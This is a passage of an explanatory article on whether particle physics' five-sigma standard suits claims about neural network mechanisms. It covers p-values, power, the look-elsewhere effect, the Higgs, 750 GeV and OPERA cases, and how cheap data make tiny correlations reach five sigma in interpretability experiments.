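# Statistical significance standards for claims about neural network mechanisms

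## What a mechanism claim is and what a p-value measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside a trained neural network, rather than only its inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field typically make mechanism claims, which are statements that certain identified parts of a network compute something specific and thereby produce a behaviour. They back these claims with experiments on the network's internal values, and often report the results with p-values and significance thresholds. Many social scientists accept a p-value below 0.05 as significant, while particle physicists want "five sigma", a p-value of about one in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery. Whether such a strict threshold would help with mechanism claims depends on what researchers are claiming and what a p-value measures.

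### The parts of a network

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer updates these vectors. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the input, while the weights are fixed after training. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. A head assigns each earlier token a share of attention, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their shares, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The network then uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

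In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name led by an average of 3.56 logits, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. They traced much of this lead to three heads in the later layers, which they named Name Mover Heads. They hypothesised that such a head both attends to the right name and copies whatever name it attends to into the prediction. The task is still in use, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

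A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can measure or alter, such as a head or a single neuron. Single neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each represent one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. The dictionary can have thousands of entries or far more, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many of them may have no causal role in the network.

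A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. For the name task, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some earlier heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from that name, and the Name Mover Heads then output the remaining name.

### Reading activations and changing them

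The easiest way to study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, such as which of the two names the sentence repeats. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information or something correlated with it. The network may not use the information, though. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

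To find out whether a component matters, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. Ablation replaces the component's normal contribution with something else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three replacements: zeros, the component's average over many prompts, and its value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a baseline. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still conveys that a name is due, but not which name.

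Patching is the more targeted procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual version as an experiment with three forward passes. The researcher runs the network on the original sentence, then on an altered one, then on the original again with one activation swapped for its counterpart from the altered run. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which sends the swapped value only to chosen destinations. They applied it to the direct route from each head to the output, using random names in the altered sentences. Patching the three Name Mover Heads sharply reduced the right name's lead, while patching most heads had little effect.

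### The p-value

In an invented example, a researcher patches one Name Mover Head on 20 sentences, and Mary's lead over John shrinks on 15 of them and grows on 5. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Here, that means patching this head makes no systematic difference, so the lead is as likely to grow as to shrink. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In this example, it is the probability that a fair coin comes up tails 15 or more times in 20 flips, which is 21,700/1,048,576, so p = 0.021.

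That is a one-sided test, because it counts only extreme results in the direction the researcher predicted. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, here 5 or fewer, which doubles p to 0.041. The one-sided version is fair only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data. Even then, a one-sided test for drops could not have detected the two heads Wang and colleagues also found, whose patching *raised* the right name's lead.

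Physicists usually restate p as a sigma level, which is the number of standard deviations z above the mean beyond which a normal curve has area p. This means p = 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the area below z.

| Sigma level | One-sided p-value | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.023 | 44 |
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 740 |
| 4σ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| 5σ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million |

Converting a p-value to sigma adds no information. The result of 15 sentences out of 20 is equivalent to about two sigma. For a two-sided test, every p in the table doubles, which is why a two-sided p of 0.05 corresponds to 1.96 sigma.

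Even an experiment this small can reach five sigma. If the lead shrinks on every sentence, 22 sentences are enough, since (1/2)²² is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. But that calculation treats the sentences as 22 independent coin tosses, and if they are one sentence with the names changed, the evidence may be much weaker. A tiny p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis or the assumptions behind the calculation, but we can't tell which from the p-value alone.

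This test would also give the same result whether Mary's lead shrank by two logits each time or by a thousandth of one. Effect size is how large an effect is, as distinct from how surely it differs from zero. For the Name Mover Heads, a natural measure is the drop in logits as a share of the original 3.56. The American Statistical Association (ASA) addressed this distinction in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Any effect, however small, can yield a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and a large effect can yield an unimpressive one if the sample is small or noisy.

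The risk of missing a real effect depends on the test's power, which is the probability that the test reaches its threshold when the effect exists. Suppose patching the head truly shrinks the lead on 70 per cent of sentences. With 20 sentences and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the researcher needs at least 15 shrinkages and will get them about 42 per cent of the time. With 100 sentences, she needs at least 59 and will get them about 99 per cent of the time. On the same data, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. At five sigma, she needs at least 75 shrinkages in the 100 sentences, and her chance of getting them falls to about one in six.

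The commonest mistake about p-values is to take p for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It cannot be that, because the calculation begins by assuming that the null is true. To get from the data to the probability of the null, one also needs to know how plausible the effect was beforehand. Imagine 1,000 proposed effects of which 100 are real, a power of 80 per cent and a threshold of 0.05. The tests will pick up 80 of the real effects and pass 45 of the 900 spurious ones. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36 per cent, are false, though every one of them had a p-value below 0.05. (Researchers who run many tests can correct for their number, which is a separate matter.)

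It is also wrong to read 1 − p as the probability that the proposed mechanism is right, because the calculation doesn't include the mechanism. Rejecting the hypothesis that patching this head has no effect leaves open every explanation in which patching has an effect. The head might copy Mary's name, it might suppress John's, or the patched-in value might disrupt later layers.

### Graded evidence or a fixed cut-off

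Statisticians have disagreed for about a century over how to use a p-value. Ronald Fisher, who set out his "tests of significance" in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), suggested one in twenty as a convenient cut-off, but he also treated smaller p-values as stronger evidence against the null. By 1956 he was recommending that researchers set the level to suit the circumstances. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead treated a test as a rule for making decisions. The researcher fixes a significance level before collecting any data and rejects the null if p is at or below it. If she always uses 0.05 and her assumptions hold, then in the long run she will reject at most 5 per cent of the true null hypotheses she tests.

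A p-value of 0.04 and one of 10⁻¹² lead to the same decision on the Neyman–Pearson view, but Fisher would treat them as very different findings. Working scientists tend to mix the two views. An author who calls a result significant because it passed five sigma is applying a fixed cut-off. If she adds that it reached nine sigma, and means this as a further point in its favour, she is using Fisher's reading. She then needs her statistical assumptions to hold far out in the tail of the distribution, where they are hardest to check.

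The ASA's statement sets no universal threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar trace its origin to a 2014 complaint by the statistician George Cobb that colleges teach p = 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because their colleges taught it. The third of the statement's six principles is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a specific threshold. The drafters accepted that practical decisions often require a yes or a no, but they wanted researchers to also weigh the study's design, the quality of its measurements and outside evidence. They also judged a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, to be only weak evidence against the null. This is a reason to require stronger evidence than p = 0.05, but it does not favor any particular threshold.

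The ASA statement on p-values leaves out power, types of error and alternative hypotheses for simplicity, and Wasserstein and Lazar report that not all of the experts involved agreed with this. Omitting alternative hypotheses leaves a gap for mechanism claims, because the dispute is often between two explanations that both predict some effect.

### Four claims about one head

A researcher who reports that a head "copies the name" may mean any of four things.

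She may mean that two measured quantities are associated, meaning that they vary together. Wang and colleagues compared how much attention a Name Mover Head gave to a name with how strongly the head's output pointed towards that name. Over 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81. If the sentences are treated as independent, a correlation of that size is about 25 standard errors from zero on the usual approximation. The result therefore passes every threshold in the table above, but it is only evidence of an association.

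She may mean that the head has a causal effect, so changing it changes the output. The path patching experiment tested this directly, and the test doesn't require knowing what the head computes.

Or she may mean that the proposed mechanism explains the behaviour, so that the model answers "Mary" *because* this head finds the name and copies it. This is a full mechanism claim, and the evidence for it is more mixed. Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending perfectly to a single name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for the Name Mover Heads, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Yet when they ablated all three Name Mover Heads, the right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. When they ablated every head outside their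 full 26-head circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of the lead.

Geng and colleagues found a more general gap between measuring the effects of interventions and recovering a mechanism. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated search methods had produced for four tasks in pretrained language models. A standard score measures how closely a circuit's output matches the intact model's after researchers replace the signals outside the circuit. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts.

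Finally, she may mean that a formula holds exactly. For example, she might claim that the name-copying head's output equals a fixed multiple of the vector for the name it attends to, on every sentence of a stated kind, with no error beyond rounding. Wang and colleagues do not make this claim. An exact identity covers every input in its domain, so it is false if the two sides differ by more than rounding on even one sentence.

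## The five-sigma rule in particle physics

The five-sigma threshold in particle physics comes from a 1968 estimate of how many false discoveries chance should produce in the field each year, not from statistical theory. The estimate concerned one kind of experiment, but physicists now apply the same threshold to many others. Anyone who wants to use it for claims about neural network mechanisms needs to know what the original calculation assumed and what else physicists do before they trust a five-sigma result.

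### A hundred thousand chances a year

In the 1960s, physicists found many new particles by photographing collisions in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Some of the new particles, called resonances, decay too quickly to leave a track. To find one, a physicist takes a group of particles that might have come from its decay and calculates the mass their parent would have had. If the parent exists, the masses from many collisions cluster around its true mass and make a bump in a histogram. If it doesn't, the histogram follows a smooth curve, called the background, apart from random fluctuations, some of which look like bumps.

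Rosenfeld's *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?* (1968) examined claims for "far-out" particles, those that did not fit the accepted scheme, in which a meson consists of one quark and one antiquark. He found no evidence for any far-out meson and argued that random fluctuations would produce about as many claims as had been published. He supported this by estimating how many chances for a misleading bump the field created each year.

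Rosenfeld used an annual survey of laboratories to estimate that about two million collisions were measured worldwide each year. A collision with several outgoing particles allows many possible groupings, each with a mass that can be calculated, so these collisions gave about 35 million masses. A typical published histogram contained about 2,500 masses, which meant roughly 15,000 histograms a year. Each had about 40 bins, and a physicist might notice a bump one or more bins wide. Rosenfeld guessed that each histogram offered between 10 and 100 chances for a deceptive bump. He used the lower figure, which gives 150,000 chances a year, and settled on "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year".

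The expected number of flukes is the number of chances multiplied by the one-sided p-value. At three sigma, that is 100,000 × 0.00135, or 135 a year. At four sigma, it is 100,000 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about three a year. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, extend the calculation to five sigma, where 100,000 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ gives 0.029 a year, or one fluke in about 35 years.

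The 35-year figure depends heavily on Rosenfeld's cautious choice of 10 chances per histogram. With 100 chances, the field would have had 1.5 million potential bumps a year and a five-sigma fluke about every two years. French, in *Meson Resonances*, a survey talk given in Vienna soon afterwards, counted histogram bins instead and got about 400,000 a year, which implies a five-sigma fluke roughly every nine years. On any of these counts, five sigma eliminates most false claims, but the exact rate of flukes is uncertain.

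Rosenfeld also made the calculation for a single proposed particle, the kappa. Physicists knew which mass to look at, so a fluke could count in only one place in each histogram, and the field produced only about 400 relevant histograms a year. He expected about one three-sigma fluke a year from these (the exact tail area gives one every two years), and thought this matched the rate of new kappa claims. A three-sigma bump was therefore much better evidence at a mass named in advance than at one chosen after looking at the data.

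How many bumps a physicist would find interesting depends on judgement and is hard to put into a formula. Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch studied this judgement with a computer program called GAME. When a colleague brought him a four-sigma peak, Lynch would draw a smooth curve through the data, as though the peak were a fluctuation. The program generated 100 random histograms from the curve and placed the real one at random among them. The two then asked other physicists in the corridors to pick the most surprising histogram. The physicists often picked a simulated one. According to a story in Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture, which Grosso and colleagues retell, the first experimenter to try GAME picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

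GAME's advantage over the calculation was that nobody had to estimate how many places a physicist had looked, because the physicists searched the simulated histograms in the same way. It also exposed the effect of choices made after seeing the data. Rosenfeld remarked that an experimenter could easily turn a two- or three-sigma fluctuation into a "four-sigma" or "five-sigma" one by choosing a generous background curve or selecting events that improved the peak.

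He advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects", though a few pages earlier he had suggested more than four sigma. He thought experimenters should publish smaller bumps too, because they had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars on their data, but should repeat the experiment if the effect was below about five sigma. Doubling the data should raise the significance of a real four-sigma peak by a factor of √2, to about 5.7 sigma. If the peak is a fluke and the new data contain only background, its significance should fall to about 2.8 sigma. French was glad to be able to ignore most of the papers he had been reading, but noted that experimenters with a four-sigma peak now had to wait for someone else to confirm it.

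### Four reasons for one number

By 2013, when Lyons reviewed the arguments for the rule in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, journals were very reluctant to print the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for a result below five sigma. He lists four reasons physicists give for the rule, two of which draw on Rosenfeld's calculation.

One reason for the five-sigma rule is that many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when physicists collected more data. Lyons accepts this as a reason for caution, but adds that someone should check whether five-sigma claims have turned out false less often than four-sigma ones.

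Searching in many places inflates the significance of a bump found in one of them, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the chance that background alone would produce a fluctuation at least as large as the observed bump at the place where it appeared. The global p-value is larger because it is the chance of such a fluctuation anywhere in the search range.

Physicists also demand more evidence for claims they find implausible, a habit that Lyons calls a subconscious Bayes factor. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after an experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose the odds are a million to 1 against a new force before an experiment, and the data are 10,000 times more probable if the force exists. The odds after the experiment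 are still 100 to 1 against it. Lyons gives the example of an experiment that seems to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists would suspect an undiscovered error in the apparatus.

The remaining reason is systematic errors, which come from a miscalibrated instrument or a wrong background estimate. They do not average out as data accumulate, and they are harder to estimate than random errors. If systematic uncertainty dominates a five-sigma result and the experimenters have underestimated it by a factor of two, the result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. A high threshold gives some protection against such mistakes. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, thinks that the original rule was mainly meant to correct for many searches, and that guarding against errors in modelling the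 detector was probably a secondary purpose.

Lyons then argues against a single threshold for the same reasons. An experiment built to measure one quantity has almost no look-elsewhere effect, and it makes no sense to penalise it because other experiments search thousands of histograms. A process that established theory predicts needs less evidence than a speculative one. Experiments also differ in how much they depend on uncertain calibration, and Lyons thinks physicists should deal with that uncertainty directly in the experiments where it arises. He suggests different levels for different searches, some of which are listed below.

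| Search | Degree of surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic error a concern? | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | None | No | 3 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetic moment | Yes | None | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| Fourth generation of quarks and leptons | Yes | Unknown mass and decay | No | 6 |
| Supersymmetry (a partner for every known particle) | Yes | Very large | Yes | 7 |
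| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Yes | More than 8 |

Physicists had already discovered the top quark in pairs and knew its mass, and the accepted theory predicted that it would also appear singly. Lyons would accept three sigma for single top production because failing to find it would have been more surprising than finding it. He offers his thresholds to provoke discussion and gives no formula for them. He may also be counting the look-elsewhere effect twice, since he means the thresholds to apply after some correction for it but sets them high for the searches where it is largest.

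The threshold also depends on how much harm a false claim would do. Physicists require only 95 per cent confidence, about 1.6 sigma, to rule out a particle at a given mass. Grosso and colleagues explain that a false exclusion does less damage than a false discovery, because the same experiment or another can still find the particle later. A false discovery may lead the field to reorganise years of theoretical and experimental work around something that does not exist.

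Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, objects that a p-value measures only how likely background alone is to fluctuate at least as far as the data, not the plausibility of a new force, the consequences of a mistake or the quality of a calibration. In his view, physicists who have properly allowed for the look-elsewhere effect stop worrying about chance at around three sigma. Beyond that, their concern is whether they have found new physics or a systematic error they failed to control, which raising the threshold to five sigma addresses indirectly.

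### The trial factor in the Higgs discovery

The search for the Higgs boson shows how much the look-elsewhere effect can matter. Theory predicted how the particle should behave at any given mass, but not the mass itself. Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, searched for it with separate detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and both announced a new particle on 4 July 2012.

At each possible mass, ATLAS calculated the p-value of the hypothesis that its data contained only background. According to Cowan, the smallest p-value was at 126.5 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV), where the local significance was 6.0 sigma, or 5.9 after the collaboration allowed for further uncertainty in its energy measurements. The global significance, over the full search range of 110 to 600 GeV, was 5.1 sigma. Grosso and colleagues give p-values of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the local result and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for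 the global one. The trial factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one, is therefore about 100.

For a narrower range of 110 to 150 GeV, the global significance was 5.3 sigma, which implies a trial factor nearer 30. The data at 126.5 GeV are the same in both cases; only the range counted as "elsewhere" differs, and no theorem determines which range is right. Cousins reports that ATLAS and CMS each gave global results for two ranges so that readers could see how much the choice mattered.

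A trial factor is not simply the number of bins in a histogram, because neighbouring masses share much of the same data. The direct way to find it is to simulate many background-only experiments, scan each one for its largest bump, and count how often that bump beats the real one. At five sigma this can take tens of millions of simulations. Grosso and colleagues describe a shortcut by Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells, based on earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies. As the assumed mass moves across the range, the strength of the apparent signal traces a wavy curve. Each time the curve rises through a chosen level, the background has had another chance to imitate a signal of that strength. The global p-value is therefore at most

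p(global) ≤ p(local) + N,

where N is the average number of upward crossings in background-only data at the observed level. Such crossings are very rare at five sigma but common at a low level, where about 100 simulations are enough to count them. A known formula then converts the low-level count into a high-level one.

In Gross and Vitells's worked example, the search range behaved like 5.58 independent regions, and the trial factor was approximately 1 + 5.58 × √(π/2) × Z, where Z is the local significance in sigma. The factor is therefore about 22 for a three-sigma bump and 36 for a five-sigma bump. It exceeds 5.58 and grows with Z because the physicist can also adjust the assumed mass within a region to best fit the bump.

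### A fluke at 750 GeV and a loose cable

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV than they expected. No known particle could explain the excess. In ATLAS, it had a local significance of nearly four sigma but a global significance of only about two, and CMS had a weaker excess at about the same mass. Theorists wrote several hundred papers about what the particle might be. By August 2016, both collaborations had collected much more data, and the excess had disappeared.

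The collaborations had not claimed a discovery, so in this case the five-sigma rule worked as Rosenfeld intended. The global significance was the better measure of how surprising the excess was, because background alone produces two-sigma excesses fairly often. The excess was more interesting because two experiments saw it at the same mass, but neither result was strong enough to rule out a coincidence.

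OPERA was an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that detected neutrinos sent through the ground from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. In September 2011, the collaboration reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Physicists combine independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 10.1 nanoseconds here, so the result was six sigma. The look-elsewhere effect was negligible because OPERA was measuring only one number.

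The main cause was an improperly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. After the collaboration corrected its timing, the neutrinos' measured speed agreed with that of light. Other detectors at Gran Sasso measured neutrinos from the same beam in 2012 and got the same result.

More neutrinos would not have exposed the fault. They would have shrunk the statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds towards zero but left the systematic uncertainty at 7.4, so the significance would have risen towards 60.7/7.4, or about eight sigma. That is roughly the level Lyons suggests for a claim of this kind. Lyons also passes on a more useful check from Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible. For OPERA,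 it would have to be about 10 nanoseconds, which is about a third larger than the estimate. The fault caused a far larger error than that.

### Equal sigma and opposite evidence

A five-sigma result can also favour the null hypothesis over the alternative the researcher has in mind. This conflict between p-values and other measures of evidence is known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lyons illustrates a simple version with two counting experiments.

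| | First experiment | Second experiment, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Events expected from background alone | 1 | 10 |
| Events expected if the proposed signal exists | 10 | 100 |
| Events observed | 10 | 31 |
| p-value for background alone | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (5.2σ) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ (5.3σ) |
| Likelihood of background divided by likelihood of signal | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁸ |

The p-values are almost the same because the two counts are about equally improbable if only background exists. But the first experiment observed exactly the 10 events that the signal hypothesis predicts, whereas the second observed 31 when that hypothesis predicts 100. For Poisson counts, the likelihood ratio in the second experiment is e⁹⁰ × (10/100)³¹, or about 10⁸ in favour of background. Even 39 events would slightly favour background, though that would be nearly a seven-sigma excess over the 10 expected from background.

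The likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, and both fit the 31 events badly, so it does not show that background alone explains them. A physicist would probably suspect a weaker signal than the proposed one, or a mistake in the background estimate.

Lindley's original version lets the alternative include a whole range of effect sizes. Bayesian statisticians then average the likelihood over that range, weighted by how plausible each size was beforehand, and compare the average with the likelihood of no effect. The resulting ratio is called a Bayes factor. Cousins shows that in typical cases the Bayes factor in favour of the null is approximately

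(τ/σ) × e^(−z²/2),

where z is the number of sigma, τ is the width of the range of plausible effect sizes, and σ here is the uncertainty of the measurement. The exponential term falls as z grows, but the ratio τ/σ rises as the measurement becomes more precise. For a fixed z, the balance therefore moves towards the null in proportion to the square root of the sample size. At three sigma, the null comes out ahead once the plausible range is about 90 times as wide as the measurement uncertainty. At five sigma, the ratio has to be about 270,000. Cousins gives examples from particle physics with ratios large enough to reverse a four-sigma result.

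Statisticians disagree about how to respond to the paradox. A Bayes factor depends on τ no matter how much data the researcher collects, so two people with different views of what is plausible will get different answers. Some Bayesians regard the paradox as a fault in Bayes factors, not in p-values. Lyons concludes that the p-value required for a discovery should become stricter as the data grow, but sees no obvious way to decide by how much, and physicists still use fixed levels. They nearly always report the measured size of the effect with its uncertainty, so a reader can see that 31 events is far from 100.

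### Moving the threshold to global significance

When Rosenfeld wrote, nobody could calculate a trial factor for an individual result, so the only protection available was to require a large margin on the local significance. Physicists can now calculate a trial factor for most searches, but by convention they still apply the five-sigma threshold to the local figure. According to Grosso and colleagues, trial factors of several hundred are common and can reduce a local significance of five sigma to a global significance of three or four. Two discoveries announced at "five sigma" may therefore have quite different amounts of evidence behind them.

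One proposal is to apply the threshold to the global significance, which is corrected for the look-elsewhere effect. A claim of physics beyond the accepted theory would need five sigma after this correction, and confirmation of a process the theory already predicts would need 3.5. Broad searches for anything unusual would report anomalies above a global three sigma, but only as leads for a separate experiment on fresh data. ATLAS's Higgs result would have narrowly passed the five-sigma test. The CMS result, with a local significance of 5.0 sigma, would have failed because the correction can only lower the figure.

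Requiring five sigma even after correcting for the number of places searched leaves a margin for searches that the correction does not cover. Cousins mentions this practice as a sign that physicists have forgotten where the five-sigma threshold came from, but Grosso and colleagues reply, in effect, that an analysis can only correct for its own search. A graduate student may count the masses in one histogram, while the head of a research programme could count every histogram in it, and the director of the laboratory could count every search by every experiment. One search at Fermilab, in the United States, scanned 5,036 mass distributions. Nobody calculates the correction for a whole laboratory.

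The proposal does not settle which search range is correct, and the review's main demand is that physicists state what they scanned and why. It also concerns only look-elsewhere errors. OPERA's global significance was as high as its local one. (Corrections for many separate tests, such as Bonferroni's and those that control the false discovery rate, belong with searches over network features.)

### What the threshold depends on

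Naimi (2026), in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*, argues that strict thresholds get too much credit for the success of particle physics and genomics, and that other checks explain more of it. Geneticists who test very large numbers of genetic variants for a link to a disease usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is stricter than five sigma. But they also check the quality of their genetic data, look for bias in how they recruited people, repeat the study in other groups, and sometimes edit the gene to see what happens. Particle physicists spend years calibrating detectors and simulating backgrounds, and compare results across different types of decay, analysis methods and experiments. They often hide part of the data from themselves until they have fixed the analysis.

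He reasons that a stricter threshold cannot repair a false assumption behind the calculation. His example is a placebo-controlled trial of an arthritis drug, in which patients may have realized from side effects that they were taking the real drug. If those patients reported feeling better because they expected to, a stricter threshold would only have produced stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion.

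Naimi does not compare fields that have strict thresholds and weak checks with fields that have the reverse, so how to divide the credit between thresholds and checks remains a matter of judgement. The 750 GeV and OPERA cases suggest that the two protect against different mistakes. A threshold could hold back the 750 GeV photon excess, which was due to chance, but no reasonable threshold would have stopped OPERA's neutrino result. Rosenfeld's field needed the stricter standard because it had so many chances for flukes. Where researchers make few comparisons and have plenty of data, chance is a smaller part of the problem and a stricter threshold helps less.

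To apply the five-sigma rule, physicists need a quantitative model of how often background alone would produce a given count, even an extremely rare one. Lyons reports that statisticians doubt whether any probability distribution describes reality so far out in its tails. He thinks that particle counts, which follow the Poisson distribution in many situations, may be an exception, but that systematic errors are not. Cousins gives a physical reason for trusting the counts. Particles of the same type are exactly identical, and the outcome of each collision is random under quantum mechanics, so repeated collisions are as close to ideal random sampling as any science gets. Physicists still have to estimate the expected count, and French had already warned in Vienna that experimenters who treated a hand-drawn background curve as exact could greatly overstate the significance of their results.

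Physicists also have a null hypothesis that may be exactly true. Cousins points out that they often believe the established laws hold much more precisely than they can measure, so a departure of any size would be important. In the late 1970s, an experiment at the SLAC laboratory in California scattered some ten billion electrons and found a left-right asymmetry of about one part in ten thousand. This confirmed a prediction of the theory that unifies the electromagnetic and weak forces. A researcher who patches an attention head has no comparable theory to predict the output if the head is irrelevant, so she has to choose a null hypothesis herself.

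Calibration allows physicists to attribute a departure from the background to nature rather than to the detector. In the Higgs search, a further uncertainty in ATLAS's energy measurements reduced the significance by only a tenth of a sigma, because the collaboration already understood its detector well. OPERA had also estimated its timing uncertainty, but the estimate covered only the errors the collaboration had thought of.

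Independent experiments can catch errors that nobody has thought of. ATLAS and CMS found the Higgs boson using separate detectors and data, and they observed it at similar rates, which is more informative than two small p-values. However, Cousins describes their analysis assumptions as partially correlated, so a mistake in a shared assumption could have misled both collaborations, however many sigma each had.

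## Very small p-values in experiments on model internals

Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent of the five-sigma rule. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes the field's standards for judging an explanation of a network as ad hoc, and Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, writes that the field lacks a standardised way to validate causal claims. The audits of circuit claims in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) use the familiar significance level of 0.05. One search found no interpretability studies with a threshold stated in sigmas, though some may exist. For now, the case for or against five sigma has to come from the experiments themselves, which differ from collider experiments in the resources needed for a new observation and in what counts as one.

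### Why p = 0.02 is a poor place to stop

A researcher who gets p = 0.02 from 100 prompts can usually run a thousand more without much effort, so she has little excuse for stopping there. This makes p < 0.001 a sensible target.

Replications in psychology provide some evidence for this advice. Main effects with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those between 0.005 and 0.05. Among papers that report many statistics, those with more than a third of their significant p-values above 0.01 replicated 33 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those with fewer.

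Part of this gap follows from how p-values are distributed. Suppose a two-sided test at 0.05 has a power of 80 per cent. If the effect is real, about 21 per cent of experiments will give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, and about 31 per cent will give one below 0.001. If there is no effect, the figures are 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore about five times as likely with a real effect as without one, while a p-value below 0.001 is about 300 times as likely. If 100 of 1,000 proposed effects are real, as in the earlier example, 37 per cent of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 will be real, compared with 97 per cent of those below 0.001.

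The replication figures may not apply to neural networks. Participants are expensive, so a psychologist who reports p = 0.03 often has a small sample and may have tried several analyses. A much smaller p-value in psychology suggests a large effect or a well-funded study. In interpretability, almost anyone can collect a large sample, so a small p-value is less useful for telling good work from bad. The figures are a reason to distrust p = 0.02, but they don't show that p = 10⁻¹² deserves more trust than p = 10⁻⁴.

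Adding data after a disappointing result also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests her data, doubles the sample whenever p is above 0.05, and then tests everything again, that chance is about 8 per cent instead of 5, and it rises further with every look. A strict threshold makes this much less harmful, because the chance of a false positive over several looks is at most the number of looks multiplied by the threshold. Ten looks at 0.001 give at most 1 per cent. At five sigma, even 100,000 looks give less than 3 per cent. This is Rosenfeld's calculation, applied to looks instead of bumps. Alternatively, she can discard the first batch and test only fresh prompts, or use an "anytime-valid" method like that of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which allows for repeated checking.

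### Five sigma from tiny effects

Cheap data also make five sigma easy to reach. If two measurements are unrelated and the observations are independent, the correlation r between them has a standard error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. An observed correlation is therefore about r√n sigma from zero, and it reaches five sigma at

n = (5/r)².

| Correlation r | Share of variance explained | Independent observations needed for 5σ |
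|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 62,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 25 million |

Fifty answers of 5,000 tokens each contain 250,000 tokens. If those tokens were independent, a correlation of 0.01 between two features would meet the five-sigma standard physicists use for a discovery, even though one feature would account for only a ten-thousandth of the variance in the other.

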